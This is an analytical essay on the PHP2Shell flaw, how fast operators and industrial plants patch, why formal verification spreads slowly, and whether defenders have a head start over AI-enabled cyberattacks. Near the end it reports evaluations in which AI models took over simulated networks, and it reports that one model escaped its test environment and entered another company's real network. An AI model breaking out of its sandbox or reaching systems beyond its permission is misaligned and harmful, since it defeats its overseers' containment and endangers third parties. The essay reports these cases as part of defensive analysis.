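*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded the first known attack attempt on October 17, three days before the leak and four days before the fix. Someone had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently. Even an operator who installed the fix within a minute of its release would have been exposed for those four days.

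Mass attack attempts began soon after the release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that 1,187 internet addresses sent attack requests to the security company's customers in the first five days. About 130 new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, with no sign of the growth that usually follows when a reliable attack method becomes public.

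Some attacks succeeded against decoy servers, which researchers leave unprotected to observe intruders. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wider wave of attacks. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), published on November 4, has a headline describing an attack method that "ravages servers," which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction.

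Nobody could have known on October 21 how hard the flaws would be to exploit. Whittaker had expected mass break-ins, and *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes their absence to the secret preparation but also to luck. Most operators had not yet installed the fix, so websites escaped mainly because the attack was difficult.

### How fast operators installed it

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed. Confirming the installation is difficult because, as sonic0002's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out, a fully patched server with Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still shows the old version number, 8.3.6. A server can also keep running the old code from memory until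 someone restarts it.

The best figures on speed come from the security firm Bitsight, which rechecked 9.47 million machines it had earlier seen running vulnerable versions. According to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S.* (2026), 26.2% of those in the United States had a fixed version by October 27, six days after a worldwide alarm, compared with 3.8% of those in China. The true shares of patched machines were probably somewhat higher, because a scan that relies on version numbers will count a patched Ubuntu server as unpatched.

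If operators had continued to fix the same fraction of the remaining machines each day, half would have been safe after about two weeks in the United States and three and a half months in China, but patching usually slows down. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) tracked the repair of an OpenSSL flaw that exposed servers' memory. Progress leveled off after about two weeks. Among the million most popular sites, 3% of those that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. The researchers also notified the owners of some vulnerable machines, who then patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than owners who weren't notified, apparently because many hadn't known about the problem.

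Many PHP servers can't get the official fix, because PHP's developers patched only versions 8.2 and later. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that version 8.1 and everything older get no official release. Estimates of how many servers this affects differ widely:

- VirusTotal (2026) identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (15%) on versions that PHP no longer supports.
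- Cisco's security group, Talos, estimated that about 50% of vulnerable systems may never get a patch, as Greig reports.
- Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found that about three in four services run version 8.1 or older.

Much of the disagreement is about which servers to count. VirusTotal divides the number of addresses known to run old versions by the number of all addresses, including those that hide their version, so its 15% is a minimum. Cran counts only services that reveal their version. That could overstate the share of old versions, because a careless owner may be more likely both to reveal a version number and to leave an old version running. Some Linux distributors also patch old versions, so an old version number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable.

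A website owner running an unsupported version of PHP has to move to a newer one, which may break the site's own code. This is more like installing a verified replacement than applying a patch, and the large number of servers still on old versions suggests that many owners put it off for years.

*Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw on October 26 that also needed a fix, but the developers did not consider it urgent enough for another emergency release.

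### Why plants take longer

A web server is one of the easiest systems to update, because its owner can try the new version on a copy and restart the real server in seconds. Updating industrial equipment takes several more steps, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023). The supplier of the control software and the plant's owner both have to test an update thoroughly. The owner may have to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead, and then check again that the system works safely.

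Waiting for a shutdown can be the longest step in installing a patch. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and patches come out at random times, the average patch waits six months even if testing takes no time. American nuclear reactors shut down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, so a patch that engineers can install only during refueling waits nine to twelve months on average. Plants with duplicate controllers can shorten the wait by updating one while the other runs.

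Recertification can also add time, as it does for aircraft software, but sometimes less than people assume. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration told makers of medical devices that it usually wouldn't need to review a device again after a change that only improved its security.

The standard CIP-007-6 legally requires American grid operators to check for new patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. An operator can therefore lawfully leave a known flaw open for 70 days, or longer with a plan.

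In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable over the internet and found that fewer than 30% were updated to a repaired version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. American PHP servers reached almost the same share in six days. The comparison is loose, because the PHP flaws were far better known than most and the industrial figures are nine years older. Careful operators also keep such devices off the internet, so well-run plants may patch faster than those in the sample, though a plant with no outside connection has less reason to hurry.

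Some equipment never gets a patch. The manufacturer may have closed or ended support, or the device may have no room for a larger program. Many such products contain PHP. Sanabria lists twelve-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and older business appliances whose control pages run on it. Their owners can't install PHP's fix and have to wait for new firmware from the manufacturer, which is unlikely to come for a twelve-year-old router. Sanabria considers these devices a low risk as long as no untrusted network can reach them.

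For equipment like this, operators can get a memory-safe or verified version only by replacing the device. According to NIST's guide, industrial systems usually last 10 to 15 years, and office computers three to five. If every controller sold from 2027 on were verified, and a plant replaced its controllers evenly over 15 years, a fifth of them would be verified after three years and half after seven and a half.

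### One replacement or many patches

Patching times are an imperfect guide to replacements, because the two jobs differ in ways that partly cancel out. An emergency patch comes at a bad moment, whereas a plant can schedule a replacement a year ahead, for a shutdown it needs anyway. One replacement may also make many later patches unnecessary.

A hypothetical pump controller needs four patches a year, and each one stops the pump for three hours. Replacing its software with a version in a memory-safe language stops the pump once for 40 hours, including tests, and removes two thirds of later patches, roughly the share of critical vulnerabilities that come from memory faults. All of these numbers except the two thirds are invented.

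| Years the controller will stay in use | Hours stopped with patches only | Hours stopped with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 120 | 80 |
| 15 | 180 | 100 |

The replacement breaks even after five years, so it is worthwhile early in a controller's life but not near the end. A verified component that also removed the other third of the patches would break even sooner.

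The time saved depends on the operator installing every patch separately. Many plants hold their patches until the annual shutdown. If a plant stops the pump for three hours once a year to install them all, the replacement saves almost no time, because the remaining patches still require that stop. An operator who never patches also saves no time, even though that plant would gain the most security. So the operators with the strongest financial reason to install a replacement are those who already patch promptly.

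A replacement also has to go through every step that slows a patch down. The supplier has to approve it, the plant has to test it, and installation has to wait for a shutdown. Each step usually takes longer for a replacement, because it may change the timing of the whole device, while a patch changes a few functions that engineers already know. For equipment that operators do patch, the measured patching times are therefore probably close to the minimum for a replacement. The exception is equipment that owners never patch but eventually replace, where a verified version can arrive with the new device on the ordinary purchasing schedule.

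### Protecting equipment that can't change

During the PHP emergency, some operators gained time with a filter in front of the server. CrowdSec's filter inspects each incoming request and blocks those that resemble a known attack. It was ready 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's fix, and it stopped a real attempt more than three hours before the fix came out. Vendors call such a filter a virtual patch. It doesn't change the server's code, so the operator doesn't have to retest that code, but it blocks only the attacks its authors anticipated.

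Industrial equipment talks in a much smaller vocabulary than a website, so a gateway in front of it can do the reverse and reject everything that isn't on a short list. A gateway for the pump controller might accept a message only if

- it is at most 64 bytes long
- it asks for a reading or sets the pump's speed
- the new speed is between 0 and 1,500 revolutions per minute.

The gateway then writes a new message with the same content and sends it to the controller, so no outside byte passes through unexamined. As with the software wrapper in the agencies' roadmap guide, a 200-byte message never reaches the faulty C code. The overflow is still in the firmware, but nobody can trigger it through the gateway.

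The gateway has to be trustworthy because it is exposed to attackers instead of the controller. Commercial firewalls are large programs with flaws of their own. A gateway that does only this one job can be small enough to prove correct, and much of the software it needs already exists. EverParse could check the messages, HACL* could handle encryption, and seL4 could isolate the gateway's parts from each other. An engineer would still have to list the acceptable messages, and for an old controller may have to work them out from recorded traffic.

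This arrangement avoids several of the delays. The owner can install the gateway without the controller manufacturer's help, and one gateway can protect a whole room of controllers. Installation may interrupt the network only briefly, and the pumps keep running on their last settings during that time. The gateway will still need occasional updates, but the owner can prepare a spare and swap the two in minutes.

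A plant can connect equipment that only has to send out data through a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on the plant's end of an optical fiber and a light sensor on the other end, with nothing that could send a signal back. Because the hardware prevents return signals, this protection doesn't depend on proving anything about software. Engineers in a distant office can watch the water level, but neither they nor an attacker can change it through that link.

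Neither device protects against an attack that bypasses it, which can happen when a technician's infected laptop, a USB stick or a forgotten radio modem connects directly to the controller. The gateway also lets through any harmful command that its rules allow. For example, if an attacker uses a stolen password to set the pump's speed to zero while the town's reservoir is almost empty, the gateway will pass the command on because it is valid. The engineer could add a rule against stopping the pump when the reservoir is below a certain level, but the gateway would then need a reliable reading of that level, and the operator would need a way to stop the pump when a pipe bursts.

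A simpler emergency measure is to disconnect the system from the network, which suits a water plant better than a website. A bank that takes its website offline closes part of its business, but a pump controller can often keep pumping while disconnected, as long as the plant has staff on site who can read the gauges and work the valves by hand.

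## Why some delays were short and others long

Verified cryptography reached Firefox users in eight months, while seL4 took 15 years to get into a mass-produced car. The table compares these two cases with nine others. A "working version" is one that somebody could have used, even if its proof had gaps.

| Case | Working version | First production use | Wide use | Guarantee | Who paid | Who decided |
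|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control, Paris Line 14 | 1998 | 1998 | More than 100 lines use another system built with the B method | Code follows its specification | RATP | RATP |
| Division in AMD's K5 chip | 1995 | 1996 | Formal checks were central to Intel's Core i7 by 2008 | Correct arithmetic | AMD | AMD |
| Unit proof at Airbus | 2001 | 2002 | Rare at other aircraft makers in 2018 | Each function follows its specification | Airbus | Airbus and certifiers |
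| CompCert | By 2011 | Nuclear plants by 2018, aircraft in 2026 | None | Correct translation from C | Inria, later its users | Equipment makers and certifiers |
| seL4 | 2009 | 2024 | None | Kernel follows its specification | Public funders, then NIO | Each device maker |
| Amazon's cloud designs | Before 2011 | 2011 | Several AWS services | Correct design, rarely correct code | Amazon | Amazon |
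| Rust in Android | 2015 | By 2022 | About half of new low-level code in 2024 | Memory safety | Google | Google |
| Rust in Linux | 2015 | By 2025, in phones | None | Memory safety | Developers and their employers | Hundreds of maintainers |
| HACL* in Firefox | March 2017 | November 2017 | Most Firefox users within weeks | Correctness, memory safety, timing | Microsoft, Inria, Carnegie Mellon | Mozilla |
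| miTLS | By about 2018 | About 2018 | None | Incomplete | Microsoft, Inria, Carnegie Mellon | Microsoft |
| Cryspen's ML-KEM | January 2024 | September 2024 | No figures | Correctness, with gaps | Cryspen | OpenSSH's developers |

### Lags by stage

The stages are easiest to separate when one group finishes a component and another ships it. This was true of HACL*, Cryspen's ML-KEM, seL4 and CompCert, so their product stages are roughly comparable. That stage took eight months for both HACL* and ML-KEM, which are cryptographic code. CompCert took about 15 years from its first evaluation for aircraft to its first certification credit in an aircraft, and seL4 took 15 years from its proof to its use in NIO's car.

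Better tools could have shortened the product engineering for seL4, but that took only about three of the 15 years of delay. For the first five years, almost no company could legally use the kernel. Another seven passed before NIO's engineers started work on their product in 2021.

HACL* was faster to produce than seL4. It appeared about a year after Project Everest began, whereas the seL4 project started in 2004 and took about five years to complete its proof. Installation took weeks for Firefox, which uses HACL*, but NIO's seL4-based kernel comes with a new car, so drivers who keep an older car never get it.

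The other short lags are harder to compare with these. RATP, Airbus, AMD and Amazon verified their own products while developing them, so there was never a finished component without a customer. Rust 1.0 was a language, and Google still had to write every component in it, so the years after 2015 also include production work. miTLS has a product date, but its proof was never complete, so the lag has no real starting point.

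### Seven possible causes

The usual explanation for slow adoption, high cost, fits miTLS but not seL4. The miTLS developers ran out of people and time before they finished the handshake proof, whereas any company has been able to use the seL4 kernel and its proof for free since 2014.

Fit with existing interfaces better explains the contrast between HACL* and miTLS, because many of the same people worked on both. Mozilla could replace a single routine with one from HACL*, but a company that switched to miTLS would have had to rewrite its applications. CompCert is a counterexample. It compiles ordinary C, so it is close to a drop-in replacement for another compiler, yet aircraft makers took 15 years to get certification credit for using it.

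Speed seems to affect adoption mainly because code that is too slow gets rejected. Mozilla generally refused slower code, and Microsoft's Azure teams set a strict performance limit for EverParse. But being fast isn't enough. LionsOS is still in hardly any products, even though it outperformed Linux in some of its developers' tests.

Most companies that succeeded with seL4 had worked with its creators or hired their former students, which suggests that a shortage of experts held the others back. Expertise matters most when the customer has to finish the engineering. Cities that bought train-control software built with the B method didn't have to, so they didn't need anyone who knew B.

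Intel is the best example of a company that changed its methods because it had to pay for a failure. Its managers apparently needed to see the $475 million bill for the division error first, even though Intel would also have had to pay for a faulty chip in 1993, before anyone had found the error. Python's developers likewise switched to HACL*'s hash functions only after a researcher found a buffer overflow in their old code.

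Certification delayed the use of the CompCert compiler in aircraft. However, the engine maker MTU had already earned credit for it under a strict nuclear standard by 2018. Certification can therefore explain some of the 15-year delay, but probably not all of it.

The age of equipment matters in power plants that run Linux kernels that predate Rust support. But it didn't stop New York from equipping the existing Canarsie Line, where old and new trains shared the track, with software adapted from Line 14.

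The number of organizations that had to agree fits the table better than any of these causes. RATP, AMD, Amazon, Google and Mozilla could each decide alone. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) gives Amazon's latest example, a set of proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon needed no outside approval for that either. Rust in Linux needed the cooperation of many maintainers, and CompCert needed certifiers. The pattern has exceptions. Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities and still moved quickly, while Python's developers could decide for themselves and took six years.

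These comparisons can't show how much each cause contributed. Seven causes, each present or absent, make 128 possible combinations, and 11 cases can cover at most 11 of them.

### Surveys of experts and engineers

In June 2020, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent experts to take part, and 130 did. One question asked what limited wider use in industry. Each expert could choose up to 12 answers, including these:

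| Obstacle | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods don't fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Formal methods don't fit into standard certification | 46.9% |
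| The cost is too high, with no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| Other approaches work better | 13.1% |

The experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues named lack of training as an obstacle to using formal methods far more often than cost. But only 15.4% thought formal methods paid off immediately, while 70.8% expected a return in the medium or long term. A manager with an annual budget might reasonably call that a cost problem. One expert also complained that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development," which supports the idea that vendors lose too little when their software is faulty.

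For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who had experience proving that code meets its specification, and analyzed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen people mentioned the expertise required, 16 mentioned slow tools, 12 the work of keeping proofs up to date, and 10 the balance of costs and benefits. These counts are probably minimums, since people may have had problems they didn't mention. Twenty-two said that verification was most useful for critical software. One interviewee described engineering teams that rejected generated code, saying "No human would write this," much as Mozilla's reviewers had.

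Experts in formal methods know where proofs go wrong, but they have already decided that proofs are worth learning, so they may overestimate how many other engineers would agree after a good course. Garavel and colleagues drew on such experts, starting with 94 organizers and invited speakers from a formal methods conference and then adding other leading figures in the field. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 had developed tools they used and only nine worked in industry.

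*What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) covered a wider group, using 1,420 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and a survey of 31 practitioners. It found that these languages were hard to learn and use. But the Stack Overflow questions came from people who had at least started using proof tools, so they leave out those who never tried them.

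*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* came closer to reaching people who decide against formal methods, since some of its 31 participants knew about the methods but had not used them. The participants worked at nine US aerospace organizations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and the aviation regulator. The main groups of barriers were education, tools, and the industrial environment (staff changes, contracts and schedules). But this survey also selected organizations and people with a known interest or experience in the subject.

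The best account from ordinary engineers comes from PROVERS, a DARPA program that tries to make formal methods usable without intensive training. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a team at the defense company BAE Systems. The engineers were skilled C++ programmers with no training in formal methods and little interest in learning an annotation language.

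In a small test, a five-line loop that added the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotations before the tool Frama-Clang could verify it. Some of these only helped prove that the loop ends, which is obvious from reading the code. The team also had no written requirements for individual functions, so there was little to verify the code against.

The engineers preferred static analysis that needed no manual preparation, but the tools produced over 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them about library code. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. On a short file with several known bugs, two tools found nothing, while the strictest gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak.

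The team did want one stronger guarantee. They hoped to check existing parsers, which interpret incoming data, against a specification, but Li and colleagues found no tool that could do this. Their report covers a single team and is not a formal user study, but it suggests that some engineers who turn down proof tools would accept the proofs if someone else wrote the annotations.

### Who pays for a proof of shared code

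Open-source software has the further problem that a company that pays for a proof may get only a small share of the benefit. Suppose 200 companies use the same library, a proof would cost $600,000, and each company would save $10,000 in emergency repairs. The proof would save the group $2 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $590,000, while its competitors would save the same $10,000 each for free.

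If all 200 companies split the cost of the proof equally, each would pay $3,000 and come out $7,000 ahead. A company that let the others pay would come out $10,000 ahead. Every company therefore has a reason to wait, and the proof may never get written. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Cheaper proofs help only once the price is low enough for one user to gain by paying it alone. An ordinary company in this example would still lose money at $60,000 but would gain at $6,000. A much larger user that expected to save $500,000 would pay the $60,000 without waiting for a lower price, and the other 199 would benefit too.

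This may be why the money for shared code often comes from unusual sources. Anthropic had a commercial reason to work on 123 open-source libraries, because it sells the AI that wrote the proofs. A center at the research organization RAND funds Galois' *High Voltage*, in which Galois and the company Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up encrypted connections with the WireGuard protocol. At the estimated $350 a line for seL4, a handwritten proof would cost about $420,000, which Linux's commercial users could easily afford between them.

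seL4's crisis in 2021 is a partial counterexample. Companies that had been using the kernel for free joined the foundation when they feared losing the people who maintained it. They had been willing to let others pay as long as somebody did.

The problem can return with every release, because a donor who pays for a library's first proof may have no interest in paying to update it when the developers change the code three months later.

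### Which causes AI removes

AI has made the most progress in removing proof labor. It can also make it easier to fit new code into old products, either by writing an adapter that gives a verified component the old interface or by proving properties of the existing code. Proving properties of the existing code leaves the product unchanged, whereas an adapter needs its own proof and may still miss undocumented behavior that customers rely on.

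Proofs should also become easier to maintain. Brugger and colleagues' interviewees generally favored verifying "frozen" code, but if AI can repair a broken proof overnight, vendors could also verify software that changes every week. There is still little evidence for this, because Google DeepMind announced its libsignal proofs only in November 2026 and nobody has yet kept such large AI-written proofs up to date through years of releases.

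Expertise is harder to classify. An AI can write the annotations that BAE's engineers didn't want to learn and draft the missing requirements for each function, but an engineer who knows the product still has to decide whether those requirements are right.

AI does much less about the remaining causes:

- Approval depends on a certifier who has to accept the evidence. AI can prepare the documents faster, but it can't take responsibility for the decision.
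- Liability depends on laws and contracts. A vendor that loses nothing when a customer's pumps fail may not pay even for a cheap proof.
- Downtime depends on when a plant can safely stop.
- Old hardware may lack the memory or the protection features that a verified system needs.

An invented schedule for a pump controller's network code shows how these causes come to dominate. It assumes that the steps follow one another.

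| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write and prove the component | 24 months | 1 month |
| Fit it into the firmware | 12 months | 3 months |
| Test it on equipment and certify it | 12 months | 12 months |
| Wait for the plant's next shutdown | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 54 months | 22 months |

AI saves 32 months here, but certification and the shutdown account for 18 of the remaining 22, so even an AI that did its part instantly could save only another four. Saving much more time would require the vendor to start certification earlier or the plant to arrange an extra shutdown. The schedule also depends on the vendor wanting to do the work. It took seven years for NIO to begin work with seL4, and an AI that writes proofs faster would not necessarily have shortened that delay.

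### Missing cases and cheaper methods

The cases in the first table aren't a random sample, because somebody chose to write about each one. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman et al., 2024), a survey of applications, has contributors from Amazon Web Services and CLEARSY, which use or sell these methods, so they know the successes well. The companies that tried seL4 and gave up appear only as an unnamed group in the seL4 developers' account.

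Measuring the delay only in finished products can make adoption look faster than it is. Suppose 20 companies try a verified component, and five ship it after two years while the other 15 abandon it. The average delay would be two years, because the companies that abandoned it aren't counted.

Some successes are also missing from the public record. Experts told Garavel and colleagues that secretive companies use formal methods without publicizing them. A chipmaker that finds an error before launch has little reason to announce it.

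Leaving a tool unused is not always a harmful delay. Airliner software had a good safety record with ordinary testing. RATP chose model checking over the B method for its interlockings because model checking suited the engineers better. Even among the formal-methods experts in the 2020 survey, 37.7% thought it was definitely or probably possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods.

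Some infrastructure may also have little to gain from verification. A water company whose controllers only send readings out through a data diode would benefit little from a proof of their network code, but anyone measuring the adoption lag would still count those controllers as delayed.

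## Whether the delay uses up a head start over AI-enabled attacks

A long adoption lag does little harm until attackers can exploit the old software, so the danger depends on how the lag compares with defenders' head start. A simple model shows how long a head start defenders would need, and tests of AI models in 2026 give a rough estimate of how long it actually was.

### How much protection a head start buys

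Suppose the clock starts when verification becomes affordable, and a dangerous attack capability becomes widely accessible H years later. New technology tends to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users switch. If half of all sites have the verified software after m years, and coverage takes T years to rise from 10% to 90%, the share of sites with protection when the capability arrives is

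p(H) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4.39 / T)(H − m)))

The constant 4.39 is twice the natural logarithm of 9, so p takes T years to rise from 10% to 90%. With m = 10, T = 10 and a two-year head start, the exponential is exp(0.439 × 8), or about 33.5, so p is 1/34.5, or about 3%.

| Case | H | m | T | Sites protected when the capability arrives | Average time a site stays exposed after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
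| Slow adoption, two-year head start | 2 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 8 years |
| Fast adoption, two-year head start | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1 week |
| Fast adoption, no head start | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 5% | 1 year |

The last column is the area between the curve and 100% from year H onward. After the capability arrives, the average site stays exposed for eight years with slow adoption and a head start, but only one year with fast adoption and no head start, even though the two cases look almost equally bad on the day of arrival.

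The numbers are illustrative, but the slow case is plausible for industrial plants. If plants replace their equipment at an even pace over 15 years, replacement alone takes seven and a half years to reach half coverage. An m of 10 years therefore leaves two and a half years to make the verified software and build it into products.

Defenders need a head start of m + T/2 to protect 90% of sites in time, which is 15 years on the slow curve and one year and nine months on the fast one. For a given T, the share of sites protected in time depends only on the difference between H and m, so cutting a year from m helps as much as gaining a year of head start.

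Most sites also run more than one piece of vulnerable software. If an attacker needs only one unverified component, a site is safe only when all its components are verified. For a site with ten components, each with an independent 95% chance of being verified, the chance of that is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each component would need about a 99.5% chance of being verified to make 95% of such sites safe.

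Assuming that updates are missed independently is probably too pessimistic, because a well-funded water company is likely to install every update and a struggling one almost none. If the same 5% of companies missed every update, 95% of sites would still be safe, so the real share of safe sites should lie between 60% and 95%.

### What AI models could do in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to fully take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average,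 compared with 16 for the next-best model. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is more relevant to power and water because it includes operational technology. The model got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack controllers. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

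AISI then built Zero Energy, a much better secured company network with no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI expected the test to remain useful for a long time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

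Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. One run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it intended. Zero Energy also had no active defenders. The results therefore overstate what a customer could do with the public version against a closely monitored network, but they still support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds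 of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

The company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category.

AI models have also broken into real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how a model escaped its test environment in July, using vulnerabilities it had discovered itself, and entered another company's working network. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cybersecurity services to the US government, but Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) also reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during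 security tests over the summer.

### Restricted and open access

The definition of a head start depends on wide access, so a capability that exists only inside one company doesn't meet it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and ban attackers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer can't take it back.

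In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. At that success rate, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 65% chance of taking over at least one.

Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report, puts its average at 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. The evaluators also gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and asked them to build attacks. The strongest models built attacks that could run any code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

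In the summer of 2026, anyone could download a model capable of breaking into a weakly defended network, but it was still mostly closed models that could turn a fault in a well-tested program into a full attack. This difference matters because verified software helps most against attacks that exploit faults in programs.

### Was the head start positive?

Whether the delay uses up the head start depends on which capability counts as dangerous. In the table, the delay starts on October 22, 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem published the first very large set of AI-written proofs about existing software.

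| Capability | Date of access | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a weakly defended network with a closed model | April 2026 | −6 months |
| Doing so with an open-weight model | Late July 2026 | −3 months |
| Taking over a hardened network with an open-weight model | March to June 2027, if the present gap continues | 5 to 8 months |
| AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure | By November 2028, according to the NCSC | At most 2 years |

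The estimate for hardened networks starts from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and adds four to seven months, the time by which leading open-weight models trail the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured that gap in July, but warns that it can't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. The date could also be earlier, because the older GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy too.

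The last row uses the NCSC's warning, in the headline of its press release *Cyber chief* (2026), of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC wants organizations to invest more in security, so its forecast may be too early. If the forecast is right, the head start is no more than two years, and on the slow curve only 3% of sites would be protected in that time.

Counting from October 22 overstates the head starts, because a maker of pump controllers could not have ordered such a proof for its firmware that day. If verification becomes affordable for such companies only in 2027, every head start in the table should be counted from then and is shorter than shown.

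With memory-safe languages, by contrast, most of an unusually long head start went unused. Rust 1.0 came out 11 years before Kimi K3, so defenders willing to write new code in Rust had a head start of that length. On the slow curve, adoption over that period would have protected about 61% of sites. But only about 7% of current embedded projects use Rust, and much of the equipment in the field is older than these projects. Even allowing for other memory-safe languages, real adoption was probably slower than the slow curve.

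### The case for provably safe infrastructure

MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro are among the most ambitious advocates of proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people can safely control very powerful AI only by building it to provably meet human-specified requirements. They expected advanced AI to make this feasible soon by automating formal verification.

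Omohundro has also applied the argument to infrastructure. Testing can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the rare input that breaks it. Few people today have the skill to find such inputs. Omohundro argues that if AI gives everyone that skill, only a proof can give an operator real confidence.

Omohundro concedes that the transition may be very hard and cost many lives, because older systems will be open to attack before anyone replaces them. Omohundro thinks society probably won't replace its insecure power-grid and train controllers until a major attack forces it to, and so wants engineers to prepare detailed designs now, to have them ready when that happens.

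The model partly supports this plan. Suppose an industry on the slow curve has protected 3% of its sites after two years, and a major attack then moves it onto the fast curve. Half the sites would have protection about 14 months after the attack, instead of eight years. But the industry can switch curves only if verified products already exist. If vendors start designing and certifying them after the attack, those steps alone could take years. Plants would also have to replace controllers much faster than they do now, and manufacturers would have to make enough of them.

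In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson doubts that proofs can offer much protection against the most serious AI threats. A proof covers only a mathematical description of the physical world where harm happens, and nobody can describe that world completely. For example, engineers formally checked the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. One analysis attributed about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson also points out that buyers can't easily confirm that a machine matches the description in its proof.

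Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but thought it would come too late to help with the harder work of modeling the world. The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, because they concern computer programs, which have exact descriptions. One reader objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the advocates needed. The advocates could prove, for instance, that a DNA synthesizer won't make listed pathogens without proving that every sequence it makes is harmless.

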